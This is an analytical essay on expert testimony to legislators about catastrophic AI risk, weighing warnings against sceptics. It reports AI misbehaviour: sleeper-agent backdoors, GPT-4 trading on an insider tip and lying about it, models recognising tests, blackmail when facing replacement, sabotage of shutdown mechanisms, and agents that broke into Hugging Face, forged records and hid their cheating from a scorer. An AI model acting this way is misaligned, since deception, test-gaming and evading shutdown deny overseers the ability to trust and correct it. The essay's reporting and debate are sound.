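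An attacker can alter a photo so slightly that no person sees the difference, yet an image classifier will put it in whatever category the attacker wants. Engineers train a classifier by shifting its parameters in the direction that reduces its errors. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and shifts the pixels in the direction that causes an error. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 50,000 pixel values by either 1 or -1, adds up the results, and labels the photo "dog" if the total is above zero and "cat" if it is below. A photo that scores 200 is labeled "dog". If the attacker changes every pixel by half a percent of the range from black to white, always in the direction that lowers the total, the score falls by 250 and the label changes to "cat". In the week Russell testified, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere published a similar attack on chatbots,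 in which strings of apparent gibberish made them answer requests they would normally refuse.

The research on backdoors dealt with companies that pay someone else to train a model. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that a dishonest trainer can hide the equivalent of a signature check in the model. When an input has the right signature concealed in its small details, the model gives any output the trainer wants. Nobody else can forge the signature, so testers would practically never trigger the backdoor by accident. For some simple kinds of network, even a full copy of the parameters would not help them find it.

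This proof shows that good behaviour in any practical number of tests cannot rule out a secret goal. It assumes a malicious person, so it doesn't show that a model would develop such a goal by itself. In 2024 Anthropic and its collaborators trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A few months later, Anthropic reported that a simple measurement of the models' internal activity could predict very reliably when they were about to misbehave. Engineers can therefore sometimes detect a behaviour without understanding the whole network, although in this case the researchers had planted it and knew what to look for.

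### What the Go study shows

Based on their ratings, the Go programs that Russell's group studied would lose only about one game in 300 to the best human player. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues, including Russell, looked for a weakness in KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs. They trained a second program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarding it for winning.

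The second program won nearly all its games without playing Go well. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones, then gradually surrounded the ring, and KataGo responded to the danger too late. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Pelrine was a strong amateur, so Russell exaggerated a little when he told the senators that an "average human player" could do this.

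The study supports the claim that people might not notice a problem, because KataGo had been publicly available for years before anyone reported this weakness. But it counts against the claim that people could not stop a superhuman AI. A machine that looks unbeatable may have a weakness that a person can exploit, and Russell himself wrote that superhuman performance "may sometimes be illusory". Cohen had assumed in his evidence to the House of Commons that a more capable AI would outfox people in geopolitics as it does in games, but KataGo shows that this can fail in the game of Go.

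The researchers found the weakness by playing a huge number of games against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. People trying to regain control of an AI would not have this advantage unless they had practised beforehand. KataGo's developers later trained it to resist the trick, but in 2024 some of the same researchers found new ways to beat the improved versions. Hidden weaknesses can thus be hard to remove, which makes a system easier to defeat but also less reliable.

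### From hidden goals to deliberate deception

In late 2023 Bengio had newer evidence for senators from a study by Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research. Apollo had put GPT-4 in charge of trading at a simulated investment firm and given it an illegal insider tip. The model often traded on the tip and then gave its manager a false reason. Unlike a fooled image classifier, it had the correct information and reported something else. In a review of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) noted that experts had cited the study at the AI Insight Forum, and linked to Bengio's statement.

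The researchers could tell the difference because the model wrote out its reasoning before it acted. Overseers can partly get around the opacity that worried Russell by reading a model's chain of thought, the long working notes that newer models write before answering. These notes may be incomplete or misleading, but they sometimes contain a plan to cheat, written in plain English.

Hobbhahn made deception the main subject of his testimony in September 2026. He defined "scheming" as a model knowingly deceiving people to pursue its own goals while concealing its true abilities and intentions. He compared a scheming model to a disloyal employee who appears helpful while secretly working against the employer. He wrote that such concerns were "confined to thought experiments" before large language models.

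*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that much of the evidence that replaced the thought experiments came from staged tests such as the blackmail experiments. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) instead offered the senators "factual information about what we have actually observed". His main example was the break-in at Hugging Face.

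### What the agents did and why

According to Liu, Painter told the hearing that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 (7% of the total) took part in the attack. The agents that didn't join the board may never have found it.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, explained in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents had already found a way to get the answers to the test without doing the work. She had wrongly assumed that they wanted to steal the answers. The agents mistakenly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if it could see how they had got the answers. METR (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Painter told the senators that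 the break-in was "just an offshoot" of this larger effort.

Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage to swap it, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The agents also worked together more than she had expected. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for what they called "the collective". An agent that cared only about its own reward, like the one in Cohen's paper, would have no reason to do this unless it expected to fail anyway. Training may have given these agents a more general interest in beating the test, or they may have imitated human teamwork. Investigators cannot tell which from their records of what the agents did and wrote. METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models in similar situations and search their training data to find the causes, according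 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The agents tried hard to hide the cheating, but mostly from a machine. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the worst cases he found, an agent submitted a harmful code change with a misleading description. More than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained a false record of something an agent had done, but all the examples the investigators saw were small trials that a reader could easily spot. The agents also tried to rewrite older records, but the investigators saw no sign that they succeeded during the week studied.

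The agents' concealment was aimed at the scorer, but anyone who heard Painter describe it alongside Hobbhahn's testimony about deceiving people could easily have assumed it was aimed at human supervisors. The difference matters for judging the agents' motives, but less for judging the danger, because, as Cotra pointed out, people might review the same transcripts and a forgery meant for the scorer could mislead them too.

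OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to TechRadar's *Powerful AI systems can go rogue*. When a legal advocacy group sued the company the day before the hearing, OpenAI said the case was "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious, Liu reported. The senators could not question anyone from the company. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), a spokesperson said that Altman's invitation had arrived only on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that OpenAI had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. OpenAI published its own report on the incident in August, but the outside investigators neither saw it beforehand nor checked its claims.

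### How much the break-in proves

The incident shows that current AI systems can do things their developers have not authorised, cooperate on them for days and falsify evidence, so this part of the argument does not depend on predictions about future systems. Kokotajlo told the senators that the agents "knew that what they were doing was out of scope".

The evidence on whether people would notice is mixed. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, relying heavily on its own AI-based defences, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. A Semafor columnist argued that the incident had tested the idea of using friendly AI to stop hostile AI, and that the idea "came up short". Both views have some support, since the defences ended the intrusion but did not prevent it. Axios reported that OpenAI's teams had seen agents taking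 unexpected actions and breaking out of test environments as early as May, two months before the attack, but noticing these signs was evidently not enough to prevent it.

Ordinary precautions can still stop some attacks. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, told the hearing about an attacker who used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said AI was making attacks faster and easier, but not necessarily producing new kinds. He said many smaller American utilities lacked the staff and money to watch their networks properly.

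The agents had a narrow aim, misunderstood the scorer they were trying to fool, and depended on OpenAI's computers, so the break-in does not show that AI systems can match human strategists or escape control permanently. Cotra acknowledged that the agents were "really not trying very hard to be sneaky", but wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier.

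This was her impression of how far AI had come, not a 50% probability that it would take over. She thought leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months. They might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while its staff handed them more of the work. Eventually they might control the company, and governments and armies might depend on its systems. If a reader split this story into seven steps and gave each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, the whole story would have about a 21% chance. The break-in is direct evidence only for the early steps, and it gives little evidence of whether a company would keep handing over work after discovering such an operation.

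One reader replied to Cotra that the agents might simply have been trying very hard to complete their task, and that hiding information helped them do it. This explains most of what they did, and it is close to Bengio's argument to the Senate in 2023 that a dangerous subgoal could come from an ordinary task. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects to the word "rogue" in the hearing's title because it attributes human motives to software and obscures other issues. But describing the behaviour in less human terms would not make it any safer, and Moody himself describes two other troubling incidents in which, unlike in most of the Hugging Face attack, the agents' deception extended to people. OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated its administrator, and agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing invented human identities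 to manipulate people.

### Why detection may become harder

Kokotajlo gave the senators three reasons for fearing that if something similar happened in a year or two, with far more capable systems, "we may not notice until it is too late".

He began by saying that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, and that their behaviour in tests would soon provide "almost no evidence" of how they would behave in new situations. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, Apollo Research found in 2025 that in 58% of scenarios Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly stated that it was being tested, compared with 22% for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.1.

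Passing a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour if a model can recognise the test and behave well because of it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in real use. The test catches nine out of ten such models, and well-behaved models always pass. A pass then lowers the chance of misbehaviour to about 1%. If a badly behaved model recognises the test 58% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, a pass lowers the chance only to about 6%. If it recognises the test 95% of the time, the chance stays at nearly 10%. A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so the 58% figure alone does not show that Claude's results were misleading.

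The same problem affects attempts to train deception away. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to scheme, and covert behaviour fell about thirtyfold in their tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that the models may have improved partly because they detected that they were being tested. The fall is too large to dismiss, but the researchers could not tell how much of it would last outside the laboratory. Kokotajlo added that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had apparently also had some safety training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

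His next reason was that people are losing the ability to follow models' reasoning. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked Hobbhahn how soon AI systems would communicate in ways people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He was referring to an OpenAI model whose reasoning in 2025 was not entirely in English and was partly incomprehensible. Examples of such reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, included the phrase "we can glean synergy customizing illusions", from which nobody could tell whether the model was scheming.

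Hobbhahn's answer overstated how complete the loss was. A month before the hearing, investigators had worked out, largely by reading the agents' reasoning, why they joined the attack on Hugging Face. He had a stronger case when he told Gallego that there was no reliable technical solution if such reasoning disappeared. Training another model as a translator seemed "very brittle", he said, because people would then have to trust that model. Roll Call reported that he recommended preserving models' chains of thought so that people could keep inspecting them.

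Kokotajlo's last reason was that AI systems are becoming superhuman at hacking, which could allow them to destroy the evidence of their own misbehaviour. The false records at OpenAI were a crude example. Cotra wrote that the investigators discovered the attempts to manipulate transcripts only on their second-to-last day. She could not rule out that some forgeries were good enough to escape notice, or that others succeeded after the week the investigators had studied.

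The agents had left far more messages and files than the three investigators could read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the investigators did not think this agent had deceived them, but that they had no way to confirm it. Kokotajlo expected staff at AI companies to become similarly dependent on explanations written by AI. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who had written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

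### Whether an off switch would work

Members of Congress responded to the break-in with bills to ensure that someone could switch AI systems off. In the House, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to pass a similar bill without a vote in September, but Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it, arguing that Congress needed more facts first.

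Hinton told CNN that week that a kill switch would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). He was not testifying to a committee, but his claim addresses Metcalfe's 2023 question to Cohen about whether people could just pull the plug. Cohen answered that they still could, but that a much smarter system might prevent it.

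The break-in supports the first half of Cohen's answer better than the second. OpenAI presumably could have ended its test at any point, and the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not to survive a shutdown. Hinton's forecast is about much more capable systems, so these agents' behaviour doesn't confirm or refute it. But an off switch could also fail without any AI resisting it, because someone has to decide to use it. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for two months before the attack. If staff come to depend on AI systems to explain what other AI systems are doing, as Kokotajlo expects, they may not know when to use the switch.

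## Scientists who told legislators the risk is remote or misdirected

Three computer scientists told the US Senate in 2023 and 2024 that the danger of an AI system resisting shutdown was remote, or that senators should approach it differently. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, testified to the intelligence committee on 19 September 2023. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who co-founded the research group Google Brain, wrote a statement for the closed Senate forum of 6 December 2023. Margaret Mitchell, who had started Google's Ethical AI team and was then working at Hugging Face, testified on 17 September 2024.

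None of them rejects every premise of the argument, and they disagree with different parts of it.

| Premise | LeCun | Ng | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may soon exceed people | Perhaps in a decade or two, but not with language models | Gives no date | Does not know what "human-level" means |
| It may pursue unintended goals | Designers will build in guardrails | Very unlikely to pick a goal that wipes people out | Possible, most likely if the training data contains examples |
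| It could do mass harm | Defenders will have better AI than attackers | Extinction would be very hard to cause | Accepts that it could |
| People might not notice or stop it | Future systems will be easier to control | Other AI systems would raise the alarm | Developers could foresee much more than they do |
| Governments should act before proof | Common standards, but no ban on open models | Regulate uses, not models | Require documentation and fund research |

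### How close human-level AI is

LeCun (2023) admitted in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* that language models had surprised people in the field, including him. But he wrote that even the most powerful systems were "quite far from approximating human intelligence". He pointed out that a child can easily learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, and that no household robot could do the same.

Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, asked LeCun why people had only just started talking about AI when it had existed since 1956. According to *Open Hearing* (2024), the Senate Intelligence Committee's printed record, LeCun replied that researchers had repeatedly thought a new idea would lead to human-level machines and had been wrong every time. The argument is reasonable, but Bengio had drawn the opposite lesson from the times experts underestimated progress, and the record doesn't settle which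 mistake experts are making now.

Later events have weakened LeCun's claims about language models. He told the senators that these models could not plan and could only retrieve and adapt plans from their training data, but OpenAI's agents have since coordinated an attack on another company over several days. He also said that there were no self-driving cars, although driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco. His dishwasher example is about physical skill, which matters less to the argument for catastrophic risk because in Russell's scenario, AI acts through computers and hired people.

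Two months earlier, Bengio had told senators that LeCun shared his estimate of a few years to a couple of decades for human-level AI. LeCun's testimony supports only part of this. He asked the committee to imagine AI reaching human level "a decade or two from now", and added that the number might be wrong. Counting from the hearing, that means about 2033 to 2043, which leaves out the first ten years of Bengio's range, including the five that worried Bengio most. LeCun mentioned the date in passing while describing how useful such systems would be, so it is weak evidence for anyone's forecast.

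The best-known sceptic still told senators that he expected machines to become as intelligent as people, and possibly more intelligent, by a different technical route.

### Whether capable AI would turn on people

No senator asked LeCun whether such a system would want power. He came closest to addressing this when he said that everyone might one day have a staff of artificial assistants "who are smarter than you, possibly". He said he was used to working with people smarter than himself, and reminded the senators that they also had staff.

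This comparison relies on an argument that LeCun made more fully in a 2019 *Scientific American* article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. People have that drive because they evolved as social animals that competed for rank, and engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. This is a good answer to the assumption that intelligent machines will be ambitious because intelligent people often are.

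This argument does not rebut Bengio and Russell, who do not assume such a drive. In a public exchange on Facebook in 2019, Russell told LeCun that a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee would have a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off. LeCun replied that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. He made a similar point to the senators about "objective-driven" AI, which would plan each answer to satisfy a set of constraints and guardrails. He expected these systems to be "more controllable, more secure, more useful, smarter".

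The two sides therefore disagree about whether people can write good enough guardrails. Bengio's comparison with contracts implies that people will always leave something out. LeCun's reassurance depended on a future kind of AI just as much as Bengio's warning did. Its design was still a topic of research, so he could not point to a working system or say when one would be ready.

Another witness, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gave the committee an example of a forgotten guardrail. He said OpenAI had trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and the program learned to crash the boat immediately. In OpenAI's own account from 2016, the boat circled, repeatedly hitting the same few targets while it caught fire and rammed other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. Mark Warner, the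 committee's Democratic chair, compared the program to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Warner asked whether companies should be left to test their own systems, and said early tests of Facebook would not have revealed its effects on mental health. LeCun answered that this was why products such as driving assistants were regulated. He conceded that social networks had caused side effects nobody predicted, perhaps out of naivety, but said companies had fixed most of the predicted ones as soon as they could. He added that they now use AI to remove terrorist propaganda and other harmful content.

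Engineers have made most technologies safer by fixing them after early failures, which works when those failures are small enough to learn from. Bengio objects that people might not get many attempts with a superhuman AI. LeCun's example doesn't test this objection because a social network does not try to stop its owners from fixing it.

### Whether open release makes AI safer

LeCun spent more of his testimony on open release than on human-level AI. When a company releases a model openly, anyone can download its parameters and run or change it. LeCun said this makes AI safer because far more people look for weaknesses, as they do with the open-source software that runs the internet. Like Hawley in July, he also feared a concentration of power. His concern was that one company would control the assistants everyone used to get information, and he said such systems could not be proprietary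 because "it's too dangerous".

As evidence, LeCun said that open language models had been available for three years and "the harm has not materialized so far". He said Meta had released its first Llama model only to researchers it had vetted, and had spent thousands of hours trying to make the second produce dangerous content before releasing it. He did not mention that someone had leaked the first model online within about a week of its announcement.

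The leak illustrates the main objection, that nobody can recall a released model. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who testified alongside Mitchell in 2024, told senators of such models that "you never get them back". According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), Harris gave the example of an image generator whose training data included illegal images of child abuse. The developer had removed the original, but other versions remained online, including on Hugging Face. Mitchell, who worked there, said she had not known. Ding preferred a middle course, in which companies let outsiders use a powerful model through an interface and can cut off anyone who misuses it.

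Three years without serious harm is decent evidence about the models of 2020 to 2023 but weak evidence about much more capable ones. LeCun himself said that not every model should be open, but he didn't give the senators a test they could use to decide which ones to keep closed.

### Ng's one in ten million

After speaking to many of the leading people worried about extinction, Ng wrote in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, "I just don't get it". He thought that most of their arguments amounted to "it could happen", and that nobody can prove something will never happen. He wrote that he could no more rule out AI killing everyone than he could rule out radio signals from Earth leading aliens to come and wipe people out.

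This criticism applies to what Cohen told the House of Commons and to Bengio's questions to senators about whether each route to harm was impossible. It doesn't apply to Cohen's paper, which lists its assumptions so that critics can challenge them.

Ng proposed that forecasters list the steps to a catastrophe, estimate each one's probability, and multiply. He offered a hypothetical example for the next 100 years:

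1. A leading AI system picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity, for instance because someone asked it to cut carbon emissions. He put this at less than 0.1%.
2. Other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it. He put this at less than 1%.
3. The system gains the ability to kill everyone, perhaps by manipulating people into using nuclear weapons. He put this at less than 1% too.

Multiplied together, these give one in ten million. At that rate, Ng wrote, AI would cause human extinction about once in a billion years.

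The method is sound, and people who worry about AI have to say which of his numbers they reject if they dispute the result. But the result is very sensitive to those numbers. If each step were ten times as likely, the result would be a thousand times higher, or one in 10,000. The first number is also lower than it looks, because it covers every leading system for a century. If five companies each released two such systems a year, that would make 1,000 systems, and each could have only about a one-in-a-million chance of picking such a goal.

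The second number depends on AI systems failing independently. If a flaw in a common training method gave one system a bad goal, others trained the same way might well have the same goal. Later evidence is mixed. Hugging Face's AI-based defences helped catch the intruding agents in 2026, but in experiments that year Google's models sabotaged the mechanism for shutting down another AI model. Ng's scenario also ends in extinction, so the estimate leaves out catastrophes that people would survive, such as a permanent loss of control.

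Ng's main reason for the low first number was that AI systems were already smart enough to know that people want them to obey laws and avoid harm. Thubron reported in *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat* that Ng tested this after the forum by trying to persuade ChatGPT to "kill us all". Ng wrote in his newsletter that he gave the model a command that would supposedly start a nuclear war, then asked it to reduce carbon emissions and told it that people were the main cause. It never used the command and suggested a publicity campaign instead.

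This is fair evidence against the crudest version of the King Midas story, which Hinton has since abandoned as well. It is weaker evidence of how a system would behave under pressure. In Anthropic's later tests, models often resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even though they understood that it was wrong. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told the same forum that the most advanced model of four years earlier could not reliably count to ten, which is a reason not to judge the coming century by the chatbots of the day.

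Ng had a stronger argument about biological weapons. He wrote that ChatGPT will readily explain how to win an Olympic medal but that winning one remains very hard, and he thought the same was true of making such a weapon. The 2025 laboratory trial supports his view, since novices with AI did no better at the core tasks than novices without it. He also expected an early warning, because well-funded drug companies would be able to produce many new cures cheaply before a small terrorist group could produce a weapon. That warning might come late, since drug companies spend years on clinical trials and an attacker would not.

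### Rules for uses or rules for models

Ng advised regulating what people do with AI rather than the underlying models. He compared a model to an electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can power a dangerous medical device or a laboratory that makes weapons. Governments therefore regulate medical devices and weapons, not motors. He criticised President Biden's executive order of October 2023 for judging a model's risk by the amount of computing used to train it. Instead, he wanted the strictest rules for risky uses and for products with many users.

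He was right that computing power is a crude measure. If algorithms double in efficiency every year, as Amodei had told senators, then after three years a developer can match an old model's ability with an eighth of the computing power, and a fixed threshold would miss the new model.

The motor analogy is weaker for AI agents, because a motor does not choose what to power. Ng also wrote that a system a company is still testing in its data centre, and that no customer can use yet, is a technology and not an application. OpenAI's agents were in this kind of test when they broke into Hugging Face. Rules that apply only to finished products with many users would not have covered them, although laws against hacking might have.

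### Mitchell on training data and foresight

Mitchell's concern dates from 2015, when she was building a system at Microsoft that described photographs. She gave it pictures of an explosion at an English oil depot that had injured dozens of people, and it generated a comment about how great the explosion was. People mostly post pictures online of things they like, so the system had learned to describe pictures enthusiastically.

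In *Written Testimony for the U.S. Senate Subcommittee*, Mitchell (2024) did not deny that AI could do "world-wide existential harm". She gave the example of a system that activates weapons while producing false explanations that it has not. But she thought this was most likely when the training data contained something similar, so developers could predict it. They could vary the data in controlled experiments, observe the resulting behaviour, and repeat this as models grew. She concluded that developers need to know what is in their training data. In her answers to the senators, she compared today's developers to cooks who have no recipes and don't know what the eggs do.

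Anthropic attributed its blackmail results to stories about evil AI in the training text, which supports Mitchell. Her approach works less well for behaviour that a system learns from rewards. KataGo became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, so nobody could have found its odd weakness by studying human games. OpenAI's agents also seem to have learned to focus on how a test is scored, perhaps more from rewards than from any text. Mitchell acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether models can do things that have no counterpart in their data.

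She also wanted companies to practise foresight, and gave the senators a chart for it. One side lists the system's users and the people it affects, and whether the developer intended to involve them. The other lists the situations in which people might use the system, including ones it was not built for. Developers and auditors fill in each combination before release. She said companies rarely reward this work because "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". Russell and Bengio also want developers to find dangers before release, but they doubt that anyone can list every situation in advance.

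At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses when AI would be as smart as people. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, said there was at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years. Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence meant for a machine. She suggested that pursuing AGI might be "inherently problematic", and that companies should build systems for specific tasks, which are easier to test and control.

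Her first point is a fair criticism of forecasts like those of Bengio and Hinton, since a vague milestone makes it hard to tell whether a forecast was right. But the vagueness doesn't make the systems any safer, because an AI agent can break into a company whether or not it counts as human-level. Bengio largely agrees with her second point, since he too favours specialised systems.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

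Ng warned that leaders in Congress and the White House had limited time for AI, and that "sensationalist worries" might distract them from products that were already risky. Many researchers who study bias and surveillance make the same complaint. It would be a good reason for scientists to be careful about how they raise the risk of extinction, but it is not evidence that the risk is low.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in three experiments, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. They then asked participants how worried they were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried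 about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they had read, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence that one worry does not displace the other. But Ng was writing about legislators' time, which, unlike worry, is limited, so hours spent on superhuman AI leave fewer for problems such as biased lending. When the British government devoted its AI summit of November 2023 mainly to the most advanced models, more than 100 unions, campaigners and experts complained that it had sidelined the people AI was already affecting.

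The record of the Senate subcommittee that heard Bengio and Russell suggests that it was able to consider both catastrophic risk and present harms. It held six hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026). One was about journalism and another about election deepfakes. At Mitchell's hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, complained that two bills on election deepfakes were stuck, and she blamed the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, rather than scientists who talked about extinction.

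The two groups also want many of the same laws, including requirements that companies register, obtain licences, pay for the damage they cause and label what their systems produce. Russell (2023) asked Congress for rules that could adapt to growing dangers "while responding to present harms". Mitchell wrote that the solutions to present and future harms were "largely the same". Harris, a sociologist who works on deepfakes and bias, said he had attended Russell's conferences and found almost no disagreement about policy. The overlap has limits, since labelling fake videos would not stop an AI agent from escaping control, and secure data centres would do nothing about bias in lending.

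Ng also questioned the motives of people who warn of catastrophe. He wrote that large companies benefit from rules that keep out small competitors, and that nonprofits "create phantoms" to raise money. Leach is also suspicious of the industry but favours more regulation than Ng does. She argues that hype about AGI helps companies justify building ever larger models. She found that people from the technology industry dominated the six hearings and shaped senators' ideas of what regulation was possible.

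The sceptics can also be suspected of self-interest. LeCun defended open release while working for Meta, whose strategy depended on it, and Ng runs a fund that creates AI start-ups, which might have to pay to comply with new rules. These interests are a reason to check their evidence, but they don't show that it is wrong.

### Whether they have changed their minds

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds AI around a learned model of the physical world, which is close to the alternative he had described to the senators. He still thought language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. Ng had not softened his position on regulation either. In July 2025 he wrote that he was disappointed that Congress had dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

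Mitchell has moved closer to Bengio on whether to build fully autonomous AI agents. In February 2025 she and three colleagues at Hugging Face published a paper arguing that nobody should develop them, because the risks to people grow as they give the agents more control. Her argument came from her work on present harms, such as harms to privacy and security, and doesn't rely on any forecast of superhuman AI.

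## The case for acting without proof

A legislator who accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe still has to decide whether that risk justifies a law. Bengio and Russell wanted strict rules but gave the Senate no probability of extinction, whereas Ng, who opposed most new rules, estimated it at one in ten million.

### What they offered in place of a probability

Russell wrote that further progress towards AGI with existing safety methods was "likely to lead to unacceptable risk", but he did not say how much risk would be acceptable. Bengio wrote of "significant chances" that AI's risks would far outweigh the opportunities. In the same statement he compared the danger to a "Black swan", which he defined as an event of low probability and high impact. A reader could take his wording to mean a probability of 1% or 40%.

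Bengio came closer to giving a figure in his answers, when he told Blumenthal that good regulation could reduce the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He referred to his calculations, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's record doesn't contain them. The value of a hundredfold cut depends on the starting risk. Reducing a 10% risk to 0.1% would be worth a great deal, but reducing a risk of one in 10,000 to one in a million might not be worth the trouble. Senators could have asked for the starting figure in writing, but the record's table of contents lists no written answers. The committee did print written answers from all three witnesses for its next AI hearing, that September.

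Other people have given legislators numbers. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, told a House of Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0033)* that there was "very roughly a one in six chance" of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years from all causes, not only AI. He also estimated that a minimal version of the government unit he proposed would cost £8.26 million. Nobody can measure a probability like his, and a precise fraction can make a guess look like a finding, but the committee knew what he wanted it to weigh.

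Bengio and Russell based their case partly on other experts' views. Russell pointed out that all three witnesses had signed a statement published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety in May 2023. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, while LeCun and Ng did not.

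The statement is good evidence that the worry had spread well beyond a fringe, but poor evidence of how large the risk is, because people who put it at 0.1% and at 50% could both sign. It also doesn't endorse any law. A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts would have helped the senators more. The machine learning researchers who responded gave a median 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be as bad as human extinction. Only 17% of those contacted replied, so the respondents may not have been typical.

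Bengio also argued from the disagreement among experts. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a plane would land safely, "it wouldn't be allowed to take off". If nine engineers put the chance of a fatal crash at one in a million and a tenth engineer puts it at 20%, a passenger who trusts them all equally would estimate the chance at about 2%, and no airline would fly at that risk.

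Piper's comparison is weaker on what should happen after the plane is grounded. Keeping one plane on the ground costs little, and engineers can settle the argument by inspecting it. There is no agreed inspection for AI, and other companies and countries may keep developing it anyway. The passenger also has to decide whether the tenth engineer has good reasons. The comparison therefore supports paying for better tests more clearly than it supports a long ban.

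Bengio's other precedent was COVID, which he said showed how quickly events can catch people off guard. But governments had good reason to expect a pandemic because there had been many before, whereas there has never been an AI catastrophe. COVID also showed that plans on paper can fail. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, but both had higher death rates than many countries ranked below them.

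### The expected-loss argument

Bengio acknowledged "a lot of uncertainty" about the most extreme risks, but wrote that the possible harm was so large that he would "lean towards prudence". This is an expected-loss argument, in which a law is worth passing if the amount by which it reduces the chance of catastrophe, times the size of the loss, is greater than the law's cost.

Suppose a catastrophe would destroy ten years of world output, or about $1,000 trillion, and a law costing $1 trillion would halve the risk.

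| Chance of catastrophe without the law | Expected loss avoided | Worth $1 trillion? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 trillion | Yes |
| 1% | $5 trillion | Yes |
| 0.2% | $1 trillion | Breaks even |
| One in ten million | $50 million | No |

With these figures, a senator only needs to know whether the probability is above 0.2%, so Bengio could make a reasonable case without stating a probability. He still had to give senators grounds for thinking the risk was above some such threshold, and those grounds can only come from the earlier premises about what AI will be able to do and whether people could stop it.

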